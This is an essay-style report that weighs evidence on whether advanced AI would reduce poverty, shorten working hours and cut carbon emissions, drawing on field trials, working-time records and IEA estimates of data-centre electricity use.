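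In 2025 India's agriculture ministry sent AI-based forecasts of the monsoon's arrival to 38 million farmers in 13 states, far more people than any of these trials reached. The timing matters because a farmer who plants after the first showers can lose the crop if a dry spell follows. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues built the forecasts by combining two AI weather models, one from Google and one from the European weather centre, with a statistical model of what a sensible farmer would already expect (*Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*, 2026).

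The statistical model matters because farmers can see whether it has rained. In one region, historical dates alone give a 9% chance that the monsoon will arrive in the week after 26 June. If it has not come by then, the chance rises to 42%. More than a week or two ahead, the AI models alone could not reliably beat this simple reasoning, but combining them with the statistical model did. By a standard measure of error, the combined forecast was about 15% more accurate than the farmer's own expectation for the week ahead, and it had a smaller advantage up to four weeks ahead.

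It is less clear how much the farmers gained. According to Agri Times' *Government pilots AI-based local monsoon forecasting to aid kharif sowing*, 31% to 52% of farmers changed their planting decisions. Aitken and colleagues argue that such changes are the right test, because a farmer who buys safer, lower-yielding seed may be better off even if profits fall that year. This test is reasonable if the forecast is well calibrated and farmers understand it, but it would be a bad test of advice in general, since the weaker Kenyan business owners also changed their decisions.

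The best evidence on income comes from an earlier trial in 250 villages in Telangana, in which Burlig, Jina and colleagues used a forecast from the Potsdam Institute in Germany that predated the AI system. NBER's *Weather Forecasts and Farming Practices in India* (2024) summarises the results. Farmers who had expected an earlier monsoon than forecast planted 22% less land and put more effort into other businesses, and their savings, net of debts, rose by $560. Those who had expected a later one planted 15% more land and spent 34% more on farming, but their farm profits did not change. The AI forecasts might have similar effects, since they give the same kind of information, although the Potsdam forecast came four to six weeks before the rains.

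J-PAL, a research network that runs trials on poverty, still describes completed studies as scarce in its *AI Evidence Playbook* (2026), but many more are coming. According to CGD's *AI RCTs Are Booming* (2026), about one in five newly registered trials in economics now involves AI, up from one in thirty less than four years ago. These trials are planned to last 11 months on average, long enough for the leading laboratories to release three new generations of models, so the trials in Kenya and Nigeria tested AI that is now old.

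### What growth would do

Even if the business adviser helped a very poor shopkeeper as much as it seemed to help the stronger owners, a 15% gain would raise an income of $2.00 a day to only $2.30, still well below the poverty line of $3.00. Only sustained growth produces gains large enough to lift most poor people over the line.

The table starts from an income of $2,000 per person, about the level in sub-Saharan Africa, and shows what it would be after five and ten years of growth. The last column shows how much lower income would be in the tenth year if growth stayed at 4% for one more year before rising to the faster rate.

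| Yearly growth per person | After 5 years | After 10 years | Loss from a year's delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | $2,400 | $3,000 | none |
| 5% | $2,600 | $3,300 | 1% |
| 10% | $3,200 | $5,200 | 5% |
| 20% (Amodei's goal) | $5,000 | $12,400 | 13% |

If Amodei's goal of 20% annual growth is realistic, a year's delay would cost the average person about $1,650 in the tenth year alone. If AI adds only one percentage point to growth, the loss that year is about $30. No whole continent has ever grown at close to 20% a year.

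Population growth makes all these figures harder to reach. The population of sub-Saharan Africa grows by about 2.5% a year. If total output grew by 20% a year, income per person would reach about $9,700 after ten years, but it would reach only about $2,300 if output grew by 4% a year.

Growth has usually helped the poor. The economist David Dollar and his colleagues found that, across 118 countries, the incomes of the poorest 40% rose on average as fast as everyone else's. But how many people cross the poverty line also depends on how far below it they start, and therefore on inequality. Martin Ravallion, a former World Bank economist, estimated that when average income rises by 1%, the poverty rate falls by 4.3% of its value in the most equal countries and by only 0.6% in the most unequal ones.

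A simple model shows why. Suppose two countries both have an average income of $5 a day, and incomes in each follow the lognormal distribution, a lopsided bell curve that fits most countries fairly well. The first country has low inequality, with a Gini index of 0.30 on a scale from 0 (everyone has the same income) to 1 (one person has all of it), and about 25% of its people live on less than $3 a day. The second has an index of 0.50, as in some of the more unequal countries of Africa and Latin America, and 48% of its people live on less than $3. If everyone's income doubles, the share below $3 falls to about 3% in the first country and 22% in the second. To reach 3%, the second country needs average income to rise nearly sixfold, which takes 44 years at 4% annual growth and between nine and ten years at 20%.

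In the model, growth reduces poverty much less if the gains go mostly to the rich. If average income doubled in the first country while its Gini index rose from 0.30 to 0.50, poverty would fall only from 25% to 22%. China's inequality rose much of that way after 1980, but extreme poverty still nearly disappeared because average income grew many times over. Very fast growth can make up for rising inequality, but growth of 5% a year might not.

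### How AI could widen the gap

Many poor people can't use AI at all. About 600 million Africans have no electricity, and only about a quarter of people in low-income countries use the internet, compared with more than nine in ten in rich ones. Microsoft estimated that about 25% of working-age people in the global North used AI in the second half of 2025, compared with 14% in the South, and that the gap had grown during the year. The UN Development Programme warned in December 2025 of a "next great divergence", in which AI would widen the gaps between countries after decades of narrowing.

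The International Monetary Fund estimated in 2024 that AI could affect about 60% of jobs in rich countries and 26% in the poorest, by replacing workers or making them more productive. Most people in poor countries work on farms or in small trade, so these countries have fewer jobs to lose at first, but also less to gain.

A more serious danger is that AI could stop poor countries from growing rich through exports, as Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz argued in 2021. South Korea, Taiwan and China did so largely by making goods for richer countries with cheap labour. Suppose a factory in Ethiopia gets an order because its workers cost $1 an hour and German workers cost $30. If a robot can do the work for 50 cents an hour anywhere, the buyer will prefer a factory near its customers, and low wages will no longer attract investment. Germany could tax the robots' owners and support its displaced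 workers, but Ethiopia can't tax owners who live in Germany.

Rethink Priorities' *What Do Increasing AI Capabilities Mean For Global Health and Development?* (2026) adds that AI threatens service exports, which some economists had hoped would replace factory work. Call centres are at risk sooner than clothing factories because automating them requires no robots. The report predicts that the profits from AI will keep going to early leaders such as the United States and China. Demand for minerals could bring money to some poor countries, but the Democratic Republic of the Congo dominates the world's cobalt supply and is still one of the poorest countries.

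The export argument also implies that delay would do less harm, at least in some countries. If cheap labour will lose its value once advanced AI and good robots arrive, each year of delay gives countries that are now industrialising more time to build skills and savings. But delay would also postpone cheaper goods and better medicine, and countries with few export factories would gain little from the extra time. Anyone who thinks AI will help the poor mainly through growth has to explain where the new jobs or transfers would come from.

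### Whether knowledge is what poor countries lack

The optimists' best reply is that AI supplies expertise where it is scarcest. Agweyu and colleagues cite an estimate that, in low- and middle-income countries, 60% of deaths from treatable conditions are among people who had already reached the health system. These patients needed better care, which includes better decisions. Before the trial in Telangana, the most optimistic farmers expected the monsoon more than two and a half weeks earlier than the most pessimistic. Mistakes like that cost little to correct, and the correction can be sent to millions of phones at once.

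New knowledge could help too. Rethink Priorities estimates that neglected tropical diseases cause about 12% of the world's disease burden but receive less than 1% of research spending. If AI makes research much cheaper, someone might develop drugs for patients who can't pay much. But companies would still earn more from rich patients, so governments or charities would probably have to pay for the trials.

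But most of the knowledge that made other countries rich is already available. China's rapid growth after 1978 began with policy changes, and its factories used machines and methods that other countries had developed decades earlier. The world as a whole isn't short of money either. If the 811 million people in extreme poverty are on average $1 a day below the poverty line, the total shortfall is about $300 billion a year, less than 0.2% of world output. Getting the money to them would cost more, but the world could already afford it, so greater wealth would not automatically close the gap.

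Rethink Priorities concludes that AI is most promising against disease, heat and bad weather, which may not be the main things holding poor countries back. Mobile money in Kenya, a useful precedent, reduced poverty and helped families through hard times, but the evidence that it raised the country's productivity is much weaker. Software that finds powerful people's unpaid taxes is useless if the government won't collect them. AI could also make governments worse, because rulers who can watch everyone cheaply and replace workers with machines have less reason to keep the public content.

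Advanced AI might overcome some of this. A system that could do nearly all mental work could advise people and also run a health service or plan a power grid, which would greatly benefit a country with few engineers. The country would still need a government willing to use the system and enough peace to build things. The World Bank estimated in 2025 that about 421 million people in extreme poverty lived in countries with conflict or instability, more than in the rest of the world. A year's delay would do the most harm in poor countries that are reasonably well governed, where people could use AI at once.

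## Leisure: what working-time records show

Of the benefits people hope for from advanced AI, only shorter working hours have a famous forecast old enough to check. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the British economist John Maynard Keynes predicted that living standards in the leading countries would be four to eight times higher within a hundred years. People would then share the remaining work in three-hour shifts or a 15-hour week. He intended the 15 hours as much for people's contentment as for production, because he expected most people to be unhappy with nothing to do.

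Keynes was right about income. The average in Britain and the United States is already about five or six times what it was in 1930. But with four years left until 2030, no country has a normal working week close to the 15 hours he predicted.

### How far hours have fallen

The average German worked 3,284 hours a year in 1870 and 1,354 in 2017, a fall of nearly 60%, according to the World Economic Forum (2021). Hours fell by about 40% in Britain and by 43% in the United States, the latter according to Economist Writing Every Day's *The Decline of Working Hours, in the Long Run and Recently* (2023). If German hours keep falling at their average percentage rate since 1870, they will reach 780 a year, or 15 a week all year round, around 2110, about 80 years later than Keynes predicted.

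Working hours fell slowly until 1913 and steeply from then until 1938. American hours have hardly fallen since the middle of the 20th century, while German hours kept falling. In an abstract reproduced in Our World in Data's *Working Hours (Huberman And Minns, 2005)*, the economic historians Michael Huberman and Chris Minns report that Americans have tended to work longer than Europeans at similar incomes since about 1900, though people often date the gap to the 1980s.

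Hours per worker understate the gain in leisure, because people also start work later in life, retire for longer and do less housework. Mark Aguiar and Erik Hurst found that between 1965 and 2003 leisure rose by about 6 to 9 hours a week for American men and 4 to 8 hours for women, although the standard working week barely changed.

### Why higher pay doesn't always buy free time

Higher productivity usually raises hourly pay, which has two opposing effects on how much people work. They can afford more free time (the income effect), but each hour off costs them more in lost pay (the substitution effect). If a woman's pay rises from $20 to $40 an hour, she can earn her old income in half the time, but a four-hour afternoon off now costs her $160 instead of $80.

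In a common textbook model, the two effects cancel out exactly. Suppose she has T hours a week to divide between work and leisure, earns w an hour, and receives another N a week from elsewhere, such as dividends. Each extra 1% of income is worth the same to her however rich she is, and so is each extra 1% of free time, with b as the weight she gives to free time. She works until one more hour of pay is worth exactly as much to her as one more hour off, which gives:

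hours worked = (T − b × N/w) / (1 + b)

In this model, higher pay never shortens a worker's week, but income from assets does. With 100 hours to divide, b = 1.5 and no outside income, she works 40 hours whether she earns $20 or $200 an hour. If dividends bring her as much as 40 hours of wages, she works 16 hours, close to Keynes's figure.

Real people react less strongly to unearned money. David Cesarini and his colleagues found that Swedish lottery winners cut their yearly earnings by about 1% of the prize. If a winner spreads the prize over 20 years, the cut equals about a fifth of the extra yearly income. At that rate, a dividend as large as a full wage would shorten a 40-hour week to about 32 hours.

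Over the long run, the income effect has been slightly stronger. American income per person grew by about 2% a year from 1870 to 2017, or roughly 18-fold, while hours per worker fell by 43%. If the share of people with jobs stayed about the same, output per hour rose roughly 32-fold. Measured in logarithms, so that the two parts add up to the whole, Americans took about a sixth of this gain as free time and the rest as income. At today's average income, it takes less than three weeks to earn the average annual income of 1870.

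If advanced AI doubled output per hour and Americans again took a sixth of the gain as free time, they would work about 11% less, or nearly 200 fewer hours a year. Each worker would eventually lose that much leisure if AI arrived a year later. But if Americans took as little of the gain in free time as they have since the mid-20th century, they would lose almost no leisure to the delay.

### Why the decline slowed

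Keynes saw one likely obstacle. He divided needs into absolute ones, which people feel regardless of what others have, and relative ones, which they satisfy only by rising above others. He accepted that relative needs might be insatiable, but thought people would soon meet their absolute needs and lose interest in earning more. He probably underestimated both kinds. A family that wants a house near a good school has to outbid other families, however rich everyone becomes. And many things people now work to pay for, such as foreign holidays and hip replacements, were rare or unknown in 1930.

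Project Syndicate's *Labor's Paradise Lost* blames distribution for the stall in working hours, arguing that the well-off took most of the productivity gains after hours stopped falling in the 1980s. This may partly explain the stall in Europe, but it is a poor explanation for the United States, where hours had levelled off decades earlier, while ordinary pay was rising fast.

Institutions explain more of the difference between countries. Huberman and Minns found that the power of labour and inequality affected hours about as much before 1913 as after 1970. An employee can rarely negotiate a shorter week alone, but a union or a law can shorten it for everyone. The economist Edward Prescott argued that Europe's higher taxes matter more, because they leave people less to gain from an extra hour of work. Taxes and worker protections grew in Europe during the same decades, so their effects are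 hard to separate.

If people work long hours mainly to keep up with their neighbours, they will probably spend most of what AI adds to their incomes rather than work less. But if the reason is that nobody offers them a shorter week, governments and unions could change that, with or without better AI.

### How much time AI saves

So far AI saves a little working time. The economists Bick, Blandin and Deming ask a sample of Americans each quarter how many extra hours they would have needed to do the same work without AI. In *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Time Savings*, they report that the average saving across all workers rose from 1.6% of work hours in early 2025 to nearly 2.2% a year later, or about 50 minutes in a 40-hour week.

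Surveys elsewhere give both higher and lower figures. In 11 euro-area countries, the typical AI user saves three hours a week, and the saving across all workers is about 3.8%, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI saves workers three hours a week, according to the study* (2026), which reports work by economists at the European Central Bank. In South Korea, Suh and Oh (2026), in *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time*, put the saving across all workers at 1.4%. These figures all depend on people guessing how long a task would have taken without AI.

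A four-day week means 20% fewer hours. The American time saving will reach 20% in about eight years if it keeps growing by a third each year, or in more than 30 years if it keeps growing by half a percentage point a year.

An experiment suggests why time saved on single tasks doesn't add up to a day off. In *Shifting Work Patterns with Generative AI*, Dillon, Jaffe and colleagues (2025) gave half of 6,000 office workers an AI tool built into their usual software. Those who used it spent three fewer hours a week on email but just as long in meetings, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *AI and time allocation* (2025). Unlike writing emails faster, shortening a meeting requires colleagues to agree.

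### What workers did with the time

The best evidence comes from Denmark, where researchers could check what workers said against official records. Humlum and Vestergaard (2026), in *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, surveyed 25,000 people in 11 occupations that AI can easily assist, including accountants, teachers and software developers. They compared AI users with similar non-users in monthly data on pay and hours. They found no effect on either two years after the launch of ChatGPT, and could rule out average effects larger than 2%.

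About 85% of the Danish users said they spent the time they saved on other tasks, and fewer than 10% took more breaks or leisure. Some of the other tasks existed only because of AI. Teachers, for example, had to detect homework written by chatbots.

The Danish records can't rule out a very small gain in leisure. If users saved 3% of their working hours and turned a tenth of that into shorter days, their hours would fall by 0.3%, too little for the study to detect. Payroll data also don't show how hard people work while they are at their desks.

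Suh and Oh surveyed 5,512 workers in South Korea and found that those who saved more time with AI did not produce more. They concluded that users had mostly taken the saved time as leisure on the job. But they estimate that extra leisure at 1.3 percentage points of time at work, well under half of the 3.8% that users said they saved. More than a third of users also said their output had fallen, which suggests that many were still learning to use the tools. The conclusion is plausible for salaried staff with a fixed amount of work, but the Danish answers suggest the opposite.

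AI may free more time at home, where people can keep whatever time they save. In *The Household Impact of Generative AI*, Blank, Schubert and Zhang (2026) use browsing records from more than 200,000 American households to estimate that adopting ChatGPT made leisure browsing about four and a half times as long and left time on useful tasks unchanged. They attribute this to people getting more done in the same time and so feeling free to relax. But if useful browsing took as long as before, the extra leisure browsing must have replaced something else, perhaps television or phone use, which the data don't cover. The study is therefore better evidence that people changed how they spend their leisure than that they gained so much of it.

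### Did AI make the working day longer?

Some researchers think AI has lengthened the working day. In *AI and the Extended Workday*, Jiang, Park and colleagues (2025) used diaries in which Americans recorded how they spent the previous day. They measured each occupation's exposure to AI by how closely its tasks match the text of AI patents. After ChatGPT appeared, the working week of people in highly exposed jobs (at the 75th percentile) grew by 3.75 hours relative to that of people in less exposed jobs (at the 25th). People in the highly exposed jobs also spent less time relaxing, socialising and travelling.

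Jiang and colleagues give three reasons. AI makes an hour of work more productive, so it pays to work more. It also helps employers monitor staff. Where workers have little bargaining power, or firms compete hard on price, the gains go to employers or customers, so workers don't become rich enough to want more time off.

The estimate is hard to believe, though the reasons are sensible. The diaries end in 2023, 13 months after ChatGPT's launch. Even in the third quarter of 2024, only 28% of employed Americans had used generative AI for work in the past week, according to The FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*. A tool that most workers weren't using is unlikely to have added almost half a day to the working week. Other changes in these occupations, such as in remote work after the pandemic, may explain part of the difference.

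Later research mostly goes against the finding. In *Artificial Intelligence and Labor Market Reallocation*, Ahn and Carollo (2026) used another large American survey and found that people in jobs exposed to AI tended to work longer hours before language models arrived, but that this link weakened markedly afterwards. Humlum and Vestergaard, whose data showed which workers actually used AI, found no change in hours.

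Contrary evidence comes from Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye's eight-month study of a 200-person American technology company. Laura Counts of the University of California, Berkeley, reports that they found employees with AI worked faster, took on more kinds of task and spread their work over more of the day, often without being asked. This may well happen in ambitious firms without showing up in national averages.

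### Trials of a four-day week

Employers can shorten the week without waiting for AI. In 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and their colleagues published the results of a trial in 141 organisations in six English-speaking countries. The organisations spent about two months cutting unnecessary meetings and other low-value work. Then 2,896 employees worked fewer hours for six months on full pay, usually by working four days a week instead of five.

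Average working time fell by about five hours a week, not the full eight. Employees reported less burnout, better physical and mental health, and greater job satisfaction. Burnout fell by about 0.4 points on a five-point scale, and improvements were largest among people who cut their hours most. The 285 employees at 12 companies that kept their usual week showed no such improvement. Much of the benefit seemed to come from better sleep, less fatigue and feeling able to do the job well. About nine in ten of the organisations kept the shorter week.

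The trial's main weakness is that the organisations volunteered. A firm that expected a shorter week to ruin it would not have joined, so the high share that kept the shorter week is little guide to whether a hospital or factory that already has trouble filling shifts could do the same. The employees also knew that favourable answers might help them keep their day off. The trial is fairly convincing evidence that people like a shorter week on full pay, but it only weakly supports the claim that most employers could offer one without losing output.

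### Free time and lost jobs

If AI removes a tenth of the work in an office of 100 people, the employer could cut everyone's week from 40 hours to 36, giving each person a free afternoon, or dismiss ten people, who would lose their incomes. Total hours fall by the same amount either way. Keynes called this kind of job loss "technological unemployment" and thought it would be temporary.

There are early signs that AI is reducing employment among the young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used payroll data on millions of Americans up to June 2026 and found no widespread job losses. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in AI-exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed occupations. Humlum and Vestergaard found a similar decline in Denmark, but it was no worse at firms that encouraged staff to use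 AI, so the Danish decline may have another cause. Ahn and Carollo estimate that language models have raised America's long-run unemployment rate by about 0.2 percentage points, with considerable uncertainty.

Free time that comes from losing a job often does harm. In the early 1930s, Marie Jahoda and her colleagues studied Marienthal, an Austrian village whose only large factory had closed. People had far more time to read, yet they borrowed about half as many library books as before.

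Money alone may not repair the damage. Reshmaan Hussam and her colleagues ran an experiment with 745 Rohingya refugees in Bangladesh, giving some of them paid work and others the same money without work. Those who worked had clearly better mental health, and about two thirds of them were willing to keep working without pay. But refugee camps offer few other ways to fill a day, so the result may not hold for people with money, friends and places to go.

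### Who would receive the gains

People will welcome freed time only if their income doesn't shrink with their hours. While employers still need workers, higher hourly pay can make up for shorter hours if workers can bargain for it, but few seem to be trying. The Boston Fed's *Workers' Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence* describes a survey in which only 14% of the workers who felt they had gained most from AI, a group that made up only 6% of the sample, said they had become more likely to ask for a raise. If advanced AI does most work better and more cheaply than people, bargaining will stop helping. People would then have to own part of the AI companies or have a government that taxes those companies on their behalf.

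Senator Bernie Sanders's 2024 bill would cut the standard American working week from 40 hours to 32 over four years, with no loss of pay. This would raise the cost of an hour's work by 25%, far more than today's savings from AI could cover. Because the bill relies on wages, it would do nothing for people without jobs. It might also push employers to automate sooner.

Sam Altman proposed a public dividend in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*. Large companies would pay a yearly tax of 2.5% of their market value in shares, landowners would pay 2.5% of the value of their land, and a national fund would divide the proceeds among all adults. Altman estimated that each American adult could receive about $13,500 a year within a decade. That is less than a quarter of a typical full-time wage, far too little to replace a lost salary. If people reacted to it as Swedish lottery winners did,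 it would shorten the average working week by less than two hours.

In its April 2026 policy proposals, OpenAI suggested both a public wealth fund and trials of a 32-hour week on full pay.

### Whether more free time makes people happier

More free time seems to help people who have very little of it. In 2021, Marissa Sharif, Cassie Mogilner Holmes and Hal Hershfield analysed data on more than 21,000 Americans and found that well-being rose with free time up to about two hours a day, levelled off, and fell beyond about five. People with that much free time are often ill or out of work, which could explain the fall. In an experiment, though, people who imagined having seven free hours a day expected to feel worse than those who imagined three and a half, unless they imagined using the time productively.

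German workers average about 26 hours a week over the year, so they would probably still welcome a further cut of a few hours. Advanced AI raises the harder question of what people would do if nobody needed their work at all.

In *Deep Utopia* (2024), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what purpose people would have in a "solved world", where machines do everything better than people, including raising children, and a pill can replace exercise. He accepts that many present purposes would disappear, but argues that pleasure and rich experience don't depend on being useful. People could also choose goals that count only if they reach them by their own effort, as golfers do when they hit a ball they could carry to the hole. Other people can supply purposes too. If your friend wants a song that you wrote yourself, no machine can provide it. Traditions can also give people purpose when they require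 a person to take part.

John Danaher, a philosopher at the University of Galway, had raised the main objection in 2017. He thinks many people would be better off without jobs, but he argued that the same technology would spread beyond the workplace into science, art and the relief of suffering, where people now find meaning because their efforts make a difference to the world. If machines took over work such as curing diseases, winning at games such as golf would be a poor substitute.

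Bostrom's example of the golfer doesn't answer this objection, but the example of the friend who wants a song partly does, because her wish is real and only one person can satisfy it. Keynes made a similar point about the idle rich of his time. He thought most of them had failed to live well, and described them as people with an independent income "but no associations or duties or ties".

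## Clean energy: estimates of emissions saved and electricity used

AI could help clean up the energy system, but it uses a lot of electricity, so estimates of the emissions it might save must also count those from the data centres that train and run it. The world is on course for at least 2.4°C of warming this century, although emissions may have peaked in 2025, according to *IEA* (Evans, 2026), a Carbon Brief summary of the International Energy Agency's latest *World Energy Outlook*.

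### Two estimates of the savings

The IEA's *AI and climate change*, part of its 2025 report *Energy and AI*, estimates that AI could avoid 1.4 billion tonnes of CO2 in 2035, about 3.6% of today's energy-related emissions, if industry, transport and buildings widely adopted existing tools. The figure excludes any breakthroughs that AI might bring. It is not a forecast, as the IEA sees no momentum towards such wide adoption and warns that the real saving could be marginal.

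*Green and intelligent* (Stern, Romani and colleagues, 2025) estimates that AI could cut emissions by 3.2 to 5.4 billion tonnes a year by 2035. Of this, 1.8 billion would come from better use of solar and wind power, 0.9 to 3.0 billion from people replacing meat and dairy with alternatives that AI helps to improve, and 0.5 to 0.6 billion from shared and electric cars.

The estimates differ mainly because they cover different things. The IEA counts only CO2, while Stern and colleagues also count other greenhouse gases, such as methane from cattle, and include some inventions, such as cheaper batteries. The two estimates hardly overlap outside road transport.

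The IEA's estimate of 1.4 billion tonnes of emissions saved is roughly consistent with its estimate of energy saved. The IEA's *Key questions on energy and AI* (2026) puts the energy saved at 13.5 exajoules, which is about what Indonesia uses in a year and 3% of the energy that final users consume worldwide. Three per cent of today's emissions is about 1.15 billion tonnes. To reach 1.4 billion, the savings would have to fall on dirtier energy than average, such as coal in steelmaking, or include changes that cut emissions without saving energy, such as cleaner fuel in cement kilns. Both are plausible, but the average unit of energy should be cleaner by 2035, so the estimate looks a little high.

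The food estimate is much harder to believe. Alternatives to meat and dairy account for more than half of the 5.4 billion tonnes, and that top figure requires them to take 27% to 50% of the market by 2035, compared with 8% to 14% without AI. Their share today is a few per cent at most, and American sales of plant-based meat fell for several years after peaking around 2020. Without food, the estimate by Stern and colleagues is about 2.3 billion tonnes.

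### How the tools work

Grid operators have to match supply to demand every second. If they underestimate the wind, they keep gas plants running and then have to switch wind turbines off. Better forecasts reduce this waste. In Chile, an AI forecast up to 15% more accurate than earlier industry standards has let the grid take in more wind power, according to the IEA.

Stern and colleagues' most optimistic assumption about electricity also concerns forecasting. They assume that AI could get up to 20% more power from the same solar panels and wind turbines. *The International Energy Agency examines the energy costs and potential savings*, a summary of the 2025 report, estimates that using 1% more renewable power would avoid about 120 million tonnes of CO2 by 2035. At that rate, saving 1.8 billion tonnes would require using about 15% more renewable power. But forecasting can mostly just recover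 power that grid operators now reject, which in most countries is well under a tenth of the total, though the share is growing. Stern and colleagues cite a DeepMind project that raised the value of wind power by 20%, but that gain came from needing fewer standby plants, not from producing more electricity.

AI can also let existing power lines carry more electricity. A line heats up and sags as the current rises, so operators often use a fixed limit that is safe on a hot, still day. The same line could carry more on a cold or windy day, and software that estimates the true limit from the weather lets operators use the difference. IEA staff write in the Italian energy journal RiEnergia that AI could free 175 GW of transmission capacity without new lines. For comparison, the IEA expects the world's data centres to grow by 112 GW between 2025 and 2030. The spare capacity won't always be where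 it is needed, but estimating line limits looks like one of the best uses of current AI, because a new line can take many years to approve and build.

New power plants also have to wait for a grid connection. American projects completed in 2023 had typically waited nearly five years from requesting a connection to starting operation, according to Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Engineers must model how each plant would affect the grid, and often have to redo the work when another applicant drops out. In 2025 PJM, which runs the grid in all or part of 13 states, began working with Google on AI tools for this process. If modelling and paperwork took two of the five years and AI made them instant, projects would still wait three years for other work, such as building substations.

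In buildings, AI adjusts heating and cooling to the weather and the number of people inside. The IEA puts the typical saving at around 10%, which fits the best measured results. In live trials at two commercial sites, reported in 2022, DeepMind's system used 9% and 13% less energy than the usual controls. AI can also shift when buildings use electricity. In eight European countries, it manages 1.5 million heating and cooling devices in 250,000 buildings, which can cut demand by 2 GW when power is short. Across all buildings, RiEnergia puts the possible saving at 300 terawatt-hours (TWh) of electricity, more than 60% of what data centres used in 2025.

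Industry accounts for 8 of the IEA's 13.5 exajoules. In steel, cement and other heavy industries, existing tools could cut energy costs by 3% to 10%. One Brazilian system predicts the temperature inside a blast furnace so that operators waste less fuel.

Most of this evidence is from single case studies, and some of the figures come from the companies that sell the software. A factory that volunteers to try the software first probably has more waste to cut than average, so extrapolating from a few sites to a whole industry is the weakest part of the estimate. The IEA seems to share this concern, since it includes data-centre demand in the main scenarios of its *World Energy Outlook* but leaves out AI's savings.

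### What data centres use

Data centres used 485 TWh of electricity in 2025. Their use grew 17% from the year before, and use by those built for AI grew 50%. The IEA expects total use to reach about 945 TWh in 2030, around 3% of the world's electricity. Its central figure for 2035 is 1,193 TWh, with cases ranging from 942 to 1,637 TWh.

Renewables would supply roughly 40% of the growth in data centres' electricity use to 2030, and gas about a third. By then, gas would provide around 30% of their electricity and coal, mostly in China, about 20%. Technology companies have also announced deals for 45 GW of small nuclear reactors, but the first will not run until around 2030.

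Because grid connections are slow, many American data centre developers plan to generate power from gas on site. They will probably build far less than they have announced. More than 100 GW is planned worldwide, but the IEA expects 15 to 27 GW to be running in 2030. Turbines break down and need maintenance, so a 1 GW data centre without a grid connection needs 1.3 to 1.7 GW of turbines. Buyers now wait five years or more for a new turbine, so on-site power may not be faster than waiting for the grid.

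Google and Microsoft both report rising emissions. Google's were 51% higher in 2024 than in 2019, and Microsoft's were 23% higher in its 2024 financial year than in 2020. These totals would be higher without the credit the companies take for contracts to buy clean power. A company can buy as much solar power over a year as its servers use, even though the servers run on gas at night. Google reported that emissions from its data centres' energy fell by 12% in 2024, although their electricity use rose by 27%. Both companies now aim to match their electricity use with clean power in every hour by 2030, which would be a much better measure than matching it over a year.

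### Avoided and added emissions in 2035

The IEA expects data centres to cause about 350 million tonnes of CO2 in 2035, roughly double today's figure. If AI spreads faster, they could cause 500 million, according to RiEnergia. The table shows both figures minus the savings, for different levels of adoption. Numbers are in millions of tonnes of CO2 in 2035, and a minus sign means lower emissions.

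| Share of the possible saving achieved | CO2 avoided | Net change, central case | Net change, rapid growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,400 | −1,050 | −900 |
| 50% | 700 | −350 | −200 |
| 25% | 350 | 0 | +150 |
| 10% | 140 | +210 | +360 |

AI would therefore break even in the central case if the world achieved a quarter of the possible saving. This test is strict because it counts all data-centre emissions against AI, although data centres also handle email, video and banking and would cause emissions without AI. If only the growth in their emissions counts, AI would break even at about an eighth of the possible saving.

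The table leaves out economic growth. If AI makes people richer, they will travel more and buy more. The IEA estimates that this could raise the world's energy demand by 0.9% to 2.6% in 2035. At today's emissions per unit of energy, that adds 350 million to 1 billion tonnes of emissions, enough to cancel nearly all of the net saving even with full adoption. The IEA warns against adding these estimates together because some are much less certain than others, but the sum is still useful as a caution. Nobody can say with confidence whether AI will raise or lower emissions by 2035, but the change will probably be a few per cent at most.

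Stern and colleagues estimate that data centres will add 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes of emissions, which leaves a net saving of 1.6 to 5.0 billion tonnes. Their figure for data centres is probably too high, because they assume that electricity gets no cleaner within each of their scenarios. But they don't count any extra emissions from economic growth, or from AI that makes polluting industries more productive.

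### Rebound, and more oil and gas

When an energy service gets cheaper, people use more of it, which economists call the rebound effect. If AI cuts the fuel a car needs per kilometre by 10% and people then drive 3% further, fuel use falls by only 7.3%. AI itself is an extreme example. The energy needed for a given task has been falling at least tenfold a year, yet data centres use more electricity every year, partly because people have moved on to video and agents, which can need hundreds or thousands of times more energy than a short text answer.

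Self-driving cars could have the largest rebound. Stern and colleagues expect AI to reduce driving by helping people share cars, and most of their estimated saving in road transport comes from this. But the IEA worries that people will leave buses and trains for self-driving cars. A commuter who can sleep or work on the way might also accept a much longer journey. Road pricing and good public transport would probably affect the outcome more than the quality of the AI would.

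Oil and gas companies also use AI to assess reserves, automate production and find methane leaks, according to *IEA*, an Energy Digital trade article on the agency's work. Finding leaks helps the climate because methane is a powerful greenhouse gas, but cheaper production means people burn more oil. Burning an extra million barrels a day, about 1% of world demand, would add nearly 160 million tonnes of CO2 a year, close to half the emissions the IEA expects from all data centres in 2035.

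### Who bears the costs

People near a data centre can face higher bills, noise and dirty air, while most people who benefit from the AI live elsewhere. *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports the results of local votes in November 2026, and *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Mahoney, 2026) describes anger over utility costs and pollution. Taxpayers also contribute through measures such as Texas's sales-tax exemption for data centres, which is projected to cost $3.3 billion, according to research cited in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

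These voters have a reasonable complaint, but data centres don't have to raise anyone's bills. If a grid has spare capacity, a large, steady customer helps to pay its fixed costs. If the utility has to build new plants and lines, other customers may have to pay for them, especially if the data centre uses less power than its owner promised. From January 2027, Virginia will charge very large users under separate rules, with minimum payments and long commitments. Such rules seem fairer than a ban. If the bans spread, they will slow AI by making it harder to build the computers it runs on.

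### What holds clean energy back

Clean energy is already growing quickly without advanced AI. Solar power met more than a quarter of the growth in global energy demand in 2025, and companies added about 110 GW of batteries, according to *Global 2025 Power Demand Rose as EV, Data Centers Grew, IEA Says* (Razzouk, 2026). According to IIR's *IEA 2026 electricity report*, renewable generation should grow by about 1,000 TWh a year until 2030, more than ten times the expected yearly growth in data-centre demand.

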